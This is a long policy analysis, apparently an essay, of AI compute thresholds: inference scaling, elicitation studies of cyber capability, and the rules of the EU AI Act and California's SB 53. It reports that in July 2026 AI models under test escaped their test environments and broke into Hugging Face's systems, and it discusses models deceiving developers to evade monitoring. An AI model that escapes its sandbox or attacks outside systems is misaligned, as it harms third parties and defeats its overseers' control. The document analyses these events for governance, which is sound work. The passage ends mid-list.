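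*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a newer estimate, based on matching public benchmark results with estimates of training compute. Ruiloba Portilla wrote it during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. To score 70% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, the best models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio is about 14, or roughly 1.2 orders of magnitude.

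The smaller model also uses less compute per token. The next table shows the compute for two models trained by the old rule of 20 training tokens per parameter.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^24 | 10^25 |
| Parameters | 91 billion | 289 billion |
| Tokens needed to score 70% | 1.6 million | 111,300 |
| Inference compute | 2.9 × 10^17 | 6.4 × 10^16 |

The smaller model uses 14 times as many tokens as the larger one but only about 4.5 times as much inference compute. It uses an extra 2.3 × 10^17 operations for each job of this size, but training it took 9 × 10^24 fewer operations. The extra inference compute cancels out that saving after about 40 million such jobs.

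A company with hundreds of millions of users would soon pass the break-even point and is better off training the larger model. Someone who wants only a few dozen very good answers would never reach it, so using more inference compute instead is most attractive to people with a few difficult tasks, who could well include someone planning an attack. The break-even figure is only a rough guide because real models differ greatly from the 20-token rule.

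### Does this defeat a training threshold?

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that performs like one trained with 10^27 when it uses 10,000 times more inference compute. The first figure is a tenth of the European threshold, and the second is ten times the American one. An earlier version of his essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, warned that inference scaling could "derail" governance by compute thresholds.

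The milder GovAI version says that inference scaling complicates thresholds but doesn't necessarily mean governments should abandon them. Models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be among them.

Ruiloba Portilla thinks the example overstates the danger. In the benchmark data, models with more training compute scored higher at any given inference budget, and performance levelled off in every period studied. In most periods, the run that used the most tokens did not get the highest score. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that inference scaling weakens training thresholds without making them useless.

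Ord and Ruiloba Portilla nearly agree on how much inference compute it takes to replace training compute. At 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for one of training, a 10,000-fold increase in inference would replace 2.9 orders of magnitude of training, almost the same as in Ord's example. They disagree about whether a small model can use 10,000 times more inference productively before it reaches its limit. Ord accepts that current methods often hit plateaus but points out that developers keep pushing them back, as with OpenAI's o3, which could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. Ruiloba Portilla's own data also show the most useful number of tokens rising over time on most benchmarks.

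Small models may gain less from extra reasoning on hard tasks. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b, which came out on the same day. The larger model gained about five times as much from extra reasoning on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, though the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench. The larger model generally had the advantage on harder benchmarks. If dangerous tasks are also hard, a small model may not be able to make up for having less training compute by reasoning longer.

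Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges an important gap in this evidence, which covers single benchmark runs and leaves out repeated sampling with a way to filter the answers. Repeated sampling is the method with the most room to grow for problems with checkable answers, which include much of hacking. The training compute figures for most closed models are also estimates.

Even if models with more training always perform better, a smaller one can use extra inference compute to reach the level of capability that first worried lawmakers. As with distillation, a regulator could offset a tenfold gain by lowering the threshold, but lowering it enough to offset a thousandfold gain on selected tasks would cover a very large number of ordinary models.

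Ord's second argument is that developers could use inference to train better models. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, had a rating of 3,055 without searching through possible moves and 5,185 with search. DeepMind had trained it by repeatedly teaching the network to imitate its own play with search, then adding search to the improved network. Language model developers might do the same with long reasoning. It is unclear whether this would work outside areas such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the results. Inference used this way would at least count toward a training-compute threshold under the European rules. But a developer might make rapid progress before anyone outside the company could see it.

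### What short tests miss

A benchmark score depends on how much compute the testers allow. If the score is still rising when they stop adding compute, it is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues measured the difference at AISI in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts at every task, with up to 999 answers per attempt, and summarized its earlier work when it ran short of space. In half the attempts, the testers told the model whether each answer was right. The table compares scores at the limits other evaluators typically use with scores at the study's higher limits.

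| Benchmark | Typical limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
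| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two programming benchmarks look small mainly because evaluators already use high token limits for them. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on both by about 25%. HealthBench scores, by contrast, barely changed even with hundreds of times more tokens. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

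Some of these gains would be hard to achieve in practice. The study counted an attempt as a success if any of its submissions was correct, but a real user would have to know which one to trust. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the testers told the model whether it was right and 9 points when they didn't. Elicitation helps most on tasks where the result shows whether an attempt worked, for example when code runs or an exploit opens a system.

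Cybersecurity tasks give models plenty of feedback. AISI and the security company Irregular each tested older and newer models with far larger token budgets than usual, and published the results in March 2026. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues report results for ten models on 71 "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens.

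AISI also has a longer exercise called The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI thinks performance would probably keep rising beyond 100 million tokens.

Newer models gain more from larger token budgets. AISI estimates that models' cyber ability improved about 60% faster over the past year when measured at 50 million tokens per task than at 2.5 million. A government that tests every new model with the same small budget could therefore underestimate both the latest model's ability and the speed of progress.

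Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* cautions that a long task needs more tokens than a short one, just as it takes a person more hours. In AISI's main result, 20 times as many tokens let models complete tasks 7 times as long, so the larger budget may mostly have given them enough room to finish. That would make the result less impressive as evidence of better thinking. It makes little difference for a safety test, because a model that runs out of tokens looks incapable whether it needed them to think better or just to finish.

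More elaborate elicitation doesn't always help. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's commercial coding agents with METR's own, more general scaffolds by measuring the length of the software tasks that each pairing of model and scaffold could complete. METR resampled the results many times to judge how reliable the differences were. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of the samples, which is a tie. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. Raising Claude Code's limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its result.

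This fits reasonably well with AISI's findings. McFadyen and colleagues also saw little improvement in software engineering beyond about 10 million tokens, while hacking scores kept rising. The advantage that the best scaffolds had on SWE-bench in late 2024 has since shrunk, although AISI can't rule out that the benchmark has become too easy. Testers may now be able to get most of a model's programming ability with a simple program and a generous token budget, but they need a much larger budget for hacking.

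### Capability tests have the same weakness

Elicitation is also a problem for tests of dangerous capabilities, which critics of compute thresholds often want the law to rely on instead. AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a danger threshold. A developer that tested it at the lower limit could honestly report that it was safe. Users might later find otherwise with a larger token budget or a better scaffold, and if the developer had already released the model's weights, it could not take them back.

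A training-compute count doesn't depend on how skilled or patient the testers are, but it stays the same after release even if the model's ability grows. A test measures ability more directly, but its result also depends on the budget, scaffold and tools used. Both measures need a margin for later improvements.

Regulators can reduce the problem by requiring tests at several increasing budgets until the score levels off. This is affordable at the budgets AISI has used. At the 50-million-token limit, an average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost around $3,600, compared with millions of dollars for a training run near the European threshold.

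AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points, so later gains take many more tokens. In its example, a 25-fold increase adds 25 points. If the pattern continued, another 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens per attempt. AISI is trying to forecast such results from runs that use fewer tokens. Testers would also have to repeat important tests after release, because they can't try methods that haven't been invented yet.

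### Does cost limit misuse?

Defenders of training thresholds can reply that extra inference has to be paid for on every answer it improves, whereas better training improves all of a model's answers. Ord points out that if a model needs 100 times more inference to reach a given level, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. Someone who stole the weights would still have to pay for the inference. This is a good reason to worry less about sudden, large-scale use of a small model that relies on heavy inference to perform far above its normal level.

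Inference costs are less of an obstacle to a single serious attack. As Ord notes, someone who wants help with only a few tasks, such as getting information about chemical or biological weapons, can afford a lot of inference for each. AISI's runs cost tens of dollars, and the working Firefox attacks that GLM-5.3 produced cost about $1,000 each. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running a standard set of benchmarks at a given level of ability falls by a factor of 73 a year. At that rate, a $1,000 attack would cost about $14 a year later. The estimate is very uncertain, but the attack would still drop to about $110 if prices fell 9-fold a year, the low end of a range the article cites from Epoch AI.

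Cloud companies could also track heavy use by checking who their customers are and keeping records of large inference jobs, much as banks do for payments. Ansari finds that the basic technology for 15 of 20 possible controls on inference is already in commercial use. But inference is harder to monitor than training, because a training run is one long job for one large customer, while inference arrives as a huge number of small requests, often from other programs. A user can spread these requests over many accounts, and inspecting them intrudes on other users' privacy. Ansari judges none of the 20 controls adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

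The records are most useful for closed models, because the developer or its cloud partner handles every request. If someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own hardware, no cloud provider has a record of that use. Even on rented chips, inference doesn't need one large data centre as training does, so Ord expects customer checks, data-centre monitoring and chip export controls to work less well for inference.

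## The European Union's line at 10^25 operations

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on the developer of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can impose the same duties on a model below that threshold if it is about as capable or influential as the leading ones. This power could make up for much of what the compute count now misses. The Commission has held it since August 2025, but there is no public record of its use on a model below the threshold. In late 2026 the threshold was still the one negotiators agreed in 2023.

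### A fixed number for a moving target

Article 51 of the Act covers models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities and therefore poses a "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets these rules. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission expects the level that counts as high-impact to change as models improve.

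The threshold therefore stays fixed while the most advanced models change. A model that led the field in 2024 can be above the line without being among the most advanced today, and a newer model can be among the most advanced but trained efficiently enough to fall below it.

A provider, the company that puts a model on the EU market, can correct the first kind of error by contesting the presumption. It must show, with actual or forecast benchmark results, that its model is not among the most advanced. It can't rely on its safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to reduce. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides and end if the Commission agrees, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

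The Commission can correct the second kind of error by designating a model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider: the model's parameters, training data and compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, its benchmark results and autonomy, its reach in the EU market, and its number of registered users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

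Whichever way a model comes to be classed as a systemic risk, its provider has to

- evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour
- assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life
- track serious incidents and report them
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack.

A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the compute line. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before pretraining begins and to keep tracking it afterwards.

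The Act's basic duties begin at a much lower line. The Commission generally treats a model as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers use about this much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. The line is only an indication, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

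A provider that releases a model under a free and open licence can skip most of the documentation, unless the model poses a systemic risk. The provider of a capable open-weight model just below 10^25 operations therefore has some of the lightest duties in the Act, although nobody can withdraw the model after release.

### What goes into the count

The Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

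| Compute used for | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including samples thrown away | Yes |
| Training existing weights that the developer builds on or merges | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher model used for distillation | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
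| Safety tests and failed experiments | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. Public synthetic data is exempt because developers may not be able to tell it from other public text.

Providers can estimate the total from a model's design, with the 6ND formula, or from its hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the share of that speed it reaches. An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilization, 10,000 of them reach 10^25 operations in about 23 days.

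The Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes to be accurate to within 30%. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose pretraining is estimated at 9.7 × 10^24 operations, that margin would allow a true figure anywhere from 6.8 × 10^24 to 1.26 × 10^25, which is too wide a range to show whether the model is above or below the legal line of 10^25.

V4-Pro also shows how much the teacher exception can matter. Reinforcement learning could easily take the model over the line, but DeepSeek applied it to separate specialist models and then distilled these into one. If the specialists count as teachers, their training is excluded from the total. But under the guidelines, everything a provider develops from one pretraining run also belongs to the same model, which suggests that the specialists' training should count. A provider could therefore defend either including that training or leaving it out.

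### A small distilled model

Suppose a company pretrains its own model with 10 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. It then uses Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, to generate 100 billion tokens of worked solutions, and trains the small model on the better half of those solutions. The estimate of Kimi K3's own training compute assumes 33 trillion tokens.

| Step | Operations | Counted? |
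|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the student | 1.2 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Generating the solutions | 2.1 × 10^22 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning the student on half of them | 3 × 10^21 | Yes |
| Training Kimi K3 | 2.1 × 10^25 | No |

The counted total is about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, or 12% of the European threshold. Including the teacher's training would raise it to 2.2 × 10^25, more than twice the threshold.

Counting the synthetic data adds little to the total here, because generating text takes so much less compute than training. The total would rise more if the teacher supplied probabilities for all 20 trillion pretraining tokens. That would take about 4.2 × 10^24 operations, more than three times the student's own pretraining, but the total would still be only 54% of the threshold.

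The Commission has good reasons to leave out the teacher's training compute. If it counted that compute, almost every small model distilled from a leading one would be subject to the full duties, including weak models that run on a phone. The student's developer also often doesn't know how much compute the teacher took. But the exception means that a student of a mediocre teacher and a student of the world's best model can have the same compute total under the law.

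### A heavily fine-tuned open-weight model

When a company modifies someone else's model, the Commission considers it the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. As a guide, the compute used for the modification should exceed one third of the compute used to train the original model.

GLM-5's pretraining took about 7.9 × 10^24 operations if Z.ai used 33 trillion tokens. If an outside company downloaded the model and used another 2.2 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.01 × 10^25, just above the systemic-risk line. But the modification would have used only 28% as much compute as the original, so under the one-third rule the company would not be a provider and would have no duty to notify. Z.ai wouldn't have to notify either, because it didn't make the change. The same could happen with any open-weight model trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations.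 The one-third rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat the company as the provider, but it would have to find the model first.

The rule can also miss large changes in ability. R1-Zero's large gains in mathematics took only about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. If an outside company had done the same to DeepSeek's base model, the compute it used would have been well below the one-third threshold.

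The Commission chose a relative limit because fine-tuning a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than fine-tuning a small one. The limit is fair to developers of different sizes, but it counts an operation spent on reasoning training the same as one spent on pretraining. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third limit and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

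If the modifier doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it, the limit becomes a third of 10^25 for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other. A company that fine-tunes GLM-5 has a strong incentive to estimate the total, because without an estimate its limit would fall from 2.6 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22.

The rules are much tighter for a company that keeps training its own model. All versions from one pretraining run count as one model, which the provider has to keep assessing. If the three Claude Sonnets with equal pretraining loss share a base, they would be a single model under this reading, and Anthropic could not restart the compute count for the stronger versions.

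### The study for the Joint Research Centre

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, asked outside experts for advice on the threshold, including Lennart Heim, who had defended compute thresholds in 2024. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) still called compute the best available proxy for a model's capabilities before release. These are their own views, not the Commission's.

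They found that the link between pretraining compute and capability had weakened as developers turned to reasoning at the time of use, synthetic data and training models on their own output. Compute still gave some idea of average performance over many tasks but did not reliably predict performance on any single task, which is a serious limitation for a law concerned with a few specific dangers. They also expected that any definition of training compute would lead developers to design models that comply on paper while avoiding its purpose. Because the field was changing so quickly, they thought their own advice would probably have been different a year earlier.

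Inference scaling was a separate problem, because it moves gains in ability to a stage the compute count doesn't cover. The compute a model uses to reason at length for a customer counts only if the developer saves that reasoning as private training data.

According to Erben and colleagues, a regulator can check a provider's declared compute total by comparing the hardware estimate with the one based on the model's design. A large mismatch suggests an error or a false statement. Undeclared runs are harder to find, but cloud companies could identify their largest customers, regulators could keep a register of big computing clusters, and employees could report violations. Erben and colleagues doubted that comprehensive verification was feasible without further laws or international agreements, and found it unclear whether the Act lets the Commission demand data from cloud companies.

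They also suggested investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. A well-distilled model would look just like one whose developer had under-reported compute, so some honest developers would be wrongly suspected. But the investigations would still be a useful way to find models worth designating.

They mainly recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. They thought 10^25 would cover too many older models, and wanted the Commission to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. They saw better algorithms as a reason to lower the threshold, but a regulator's limited staff and society's growing ability to cope with older models as reasons to raise it. They argued that the threshold need not be perfect because the Commission can designate models below it.

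At the higher threshold, the leading open-weight models would probably all fall outside the presumption, and the Commission would have to designate each one individually to cover them.

### More models above the line, and more ability below it

As of June 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP. They came from 12 developers, and the first was GPT-4 in March 2023 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months.

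In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, three to nine times Epoch's count. They extrapolated from models released between 2017 and 2023, before reasoning training changed how developers spend compute, so the range may be too narrow.

The regulator's workload should grow more slowly than the number of models, because Epoch's 33 models average almost three per developer and a provider can use some of the same procedures for all of its models. Several releases from one pretraining run can also legally count as one model. Still, 100 or more models would be far above the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues thought worth close attention, and the fixed line does not separate those from the rest.

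The counts are also weak where developers disclose too little, because Epoch then estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. This works only as long as ability rises with training compute. An efficient model with high scores could be on the list even though its training took far fewer than 10^25 operations.

The compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. The rule fails when a model below the line comes close to the current frontier, as R1 did in January 2025, or reaches an older level of ability that is still dangerous. Falling compute alone is not a failure of the rule, because the Act isn't meant to cover every model as capable as those of 2023.

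### The position in late 2026

The Commission can change the number without new legislation, through a delegated act, which Parliament and the member states can block. Under Article 51, as published on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "shall" do so "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. Three years of rapid progress seem to meet that condition, but the Act sets no deadline.

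The EU has faced plenty of pressure to change the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher number to spare their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a way to rebut the presumption. In November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying its digital laws, and the technology lobby group CCIA complained that it had missed a chance to raise the "outdated compute threshold", according to Euronews (2025). All of this pressure was more about the rules covering too many models than too few, since companies have no reason to lobby for rules that cover more of their models.

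Parliament and the member states adopted the resulting amendment to the AI Act on 29 May 2026, postponing deadlines for high-risk AI systems (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, updated version). Rijo still gave the threshold as 10^25 operations in October 2026.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, the Commission can now demand information and access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the guidelines, it can also have a model recalled from the market.

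Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that by October the EU had begun to look into OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. The dispute is over whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment, and has little to do with how much compute the models used.

Designation has made less progress. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions no designated model. Earlier in the year, the Commission put off work on the criteria for designation, according to an internal document described in Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarizes the same document, lists a review of the compute threshold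 among the priorities. The Commission had apparently decided to review the threshold first and leave designation, the means of correcting it, for later.

### How much designation can repair

Designation works well for a closed model that gets unusual ability from little compute. Its provider controls every copy, so the Commission can demand access, have the model tested and require better safeguards while customers are using it. A provider that wants to keep selling in Europe has a good reason to cooperate.

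The Commission first has to notice such a model, and it may not do so until the model is released, because a provider below the threshold doesn't have to notify anyone. The scientific panel could alert the Commission, but its 60 experts had only recently held their first meeting when enforcement began.

The next requirement is evidence of what the model can do. Running the tests is affordable, but testers skilled enough to bring out a model's full ability are scarcer. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, its AI Office was still asking experts how to evaluate systemic-risk models. The office also depends heavily on what companies choose to measure. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that providers decide what counts as safe, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and that they don't have to disclose these as decisions.

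The hardest part of designation may be the legal standard, which requires a model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent to those of the most advanced models. An open-weight model six months behind could fail the comparison on capabilities even if it is good enough at hacking to do serious damage. The Commission could then rely on the model's impact, but user numbers are a poor measure of impact when people download a model and run it themselves. Until the Commission settles its criteria, developers can't tell which models are at risk of designation. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

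For open-weight models, a correct designation can still come too late. The provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the designation, and by then thousands of people may have copies of the model. A recall would remove the model from official download pages and European cloud services, but people who had already downloaded it would keep their copies. To have much effect, the Commission would have to assess such a model before release. Its guidelines encourage providers to cooperate informally during training, but a developer that expects to finish just below 10^25 operations has little to gain by drawing attention to itself.

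## California's line at 10^26 and the Hugging Face incident

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold ten times as high as the European one. Only the Legislature can change that threshold, and the state has no power comparable to the European Commission's to designate a model below it. In July 2026, nearly seven months after the law took effect, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had no duty to report this to the state, mainly because the law defines a reportable incident very narrowly. The compute threshold does little to explain why OpenAI had no duty to report, though it could matter more once lawmakers widen that definition.

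### Who SB 53 covers

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer can't avoid the threshold by training with whole-number arithmetic. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change by the developer.

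The definition doesn't mention the compute used to generate synthetic data or to train a teacher model. The small model distilled from Kimi K3 in the earlier example would reach only about 1% of California's threshold.

A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, but it seems that the company must use that much compute itself. Suppose one company releases an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and another downloads it and uses 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model. On the most natural reading, however, neither company is a frontier developer, so nobody would have any duties for the model. Europe's one-third rule can have the same effect.

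The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates.

| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Publish a short report with each new model (release date, languages, intended uses and so on) | All frontier developers |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers |
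| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers |
| Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year | Large ones only |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model | Large ones only |
| Send the state confidential summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Large ones only |

Revenue reasonably indicates which companies can afford to comply, but it has little to do with how dangerous their models are. A new laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sold almost nothing is not "large", whatever its model can do. It would still have to report incidents, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.01% of revenue, whereas the European Commission could fine the same company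 $300 million.

Developers don't have to publish how much compute a model took or notify the state when they cross the line, so outsiders often can't tell whether the law covers a particular model. In Europe, providers must notify the Commission when a model crosses the EU's threshold.

### How the power to update became an annual report

SB 53 is the second attempt at such a law. The first, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would also have created a Board of Frontier Models that could change the law's scope by regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In his veto message, reprinted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2025) analysis of SB 53, he warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He thought a law aimed only at the largest models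 could give the public a false sense of security. Livermore's analysts had used the phrase "false sense of security" about the MTOPS limits and clusters.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold, so his objection applies to it too. But SB 53 requires much less of developers. They mostly have to explain what they do, whereas SB 1047 would have required outside audits and safeguards before training.

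After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts to advise on a replacement. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), they agreed with earlier researchers that no single threshold was adequate. They recommended that lawmakers provide a way to change what a threshold measures as well as its value, citing the EU's list of alternative criteria and its scientific panel as an example.

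In July 2025, SB 53 still included a version of this flexibility. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Attorney General could update the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Lawmakers had removed that power by September, which the committee said was "to address opposition concerns". Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, and three more business groups opposed it unless lawmakers amended it further. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

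Lawmakers weakened the bill in other ways at the same time. They dropped the independent audits due to start in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed models below the compute threshold from the bill.

There are reasonable arguments for leaving the definition to the Legislature. Developers plan large training runs long in advance and want to know which rules will apply. Who has to obey a law is also a political question, which elected lawmakers may be better placed to answer than a prosecutor. But the Legislature is slow, and it now has to pass a bill whenever the definition needs to change.

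The law gives the state's Department of Technology an advisory role in place of the Attorney General's power. The department must recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether and how to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The yearly schedule avoids the irregular reviews of the MTOPS limits, but only the Legislature can change the definitions.

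The committee expected that more efficient training might reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model, and that compute might stop being the best proxy. It therefore said that the department could recommend criteria based on capabilities. The department's instructions make this harder than it sounds. It has to take into account

- thresholds in federal law and international standards, and align with a federal definition where that fits the law's purposes
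- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether a developer can tell before training or release that the law will apply
- how simple the definition is to apply
- whether outsiders can verify the result.

A compute count does well on early warning and simplicity, where a capability test does badly. The compute count does less well on verification, because California doesn't require developers to disclose their compute. A department that followed the list closely would probably keep a compute threshold and adjust the number.

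The review also has a narrow aim, which is to make sure that the definition covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The department therefore has a good reason to lower the line if developers can now build leading models with less than 10^26 operations. It has much less reason to cover an open-weight model that is six months behind the leaders, even if that model can already do serious damage.

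The Legislature knew about this problem but treated it as a future risk and left it to a later law. It wrote in the statute's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk, and additional legislation may be needed".

The California Department of Technology accepted public comments on the definitions until 1 June 2026, so commenters could not take into account anything the events of July revealed about the law's scope.

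### Why OpenAI didn't have to report the July incident

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. OpenAI made its incident public itself. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the OpenAI incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules. New York and Illinois had passed similar laws, but neither was in force yet.

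People have explained the gap in different ways. The models may have been below the compute threshold, the event may not have counted as a reportable incident, or the law may not have applied to models still being tested. The text of the statute settles most of these questions.

SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" involving one of its frontier models. There are four kinds:

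| Kind of incident | Does the July incident fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury | No: nobody reported an injury |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | The conduct fits, but the known harm was far too small |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury | Control was lost, but nobody reported an injury |
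| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The second kind depends on the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which has two parts. The July incident closely matches the first, which covers what the model does, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. But a break-in at one company falls far short of the second, which requires a single incident to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

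The fourth kind doesn't require anyone to get hurt, so it is the most likely to create a duty to report. It has an exception for behaviour during an evaluation designed to bring out this kind of deception. METR, which published a brief independent investigation in August 2026, describes the test as a cybersecurity evaluation. A test of hacking skill isn't obviously designed to make a model deceive its own developer, so the exception might not apply. But the state would still have to show that the models used deception against OpenAI and that the incident demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Breaking out alone might not count as deception. The developer also judges all of this first, because it decides whether to file a report.

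According to the committee, the September 2025 amendments narrowed the definition so that some kinds of incident count only if they result in harm. Under the earlier wording, OpenAI might have had to report a loss of control even though nobody was injured.

SB 53's reporting duty covers incidents involving any of a developer's frontier models, released or not, so the models were not exempt merely because they were being tested. The state's reporting form must ask whether the incident was connected with internal use. Release matters for other duties, such as the report that accompanies a new model. A model still in training could fall outside the law until it has used 10^26 operations, even if its developer is already a frontier developer.

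The compute line might have excluded the two models, but OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute they took. It is possible to work out how much this matters by changing one part of the law at a time:

- If the Legislature had set no compute line at all, the incident would still have failed the first three tests, and the fourth would have been just as arguable.
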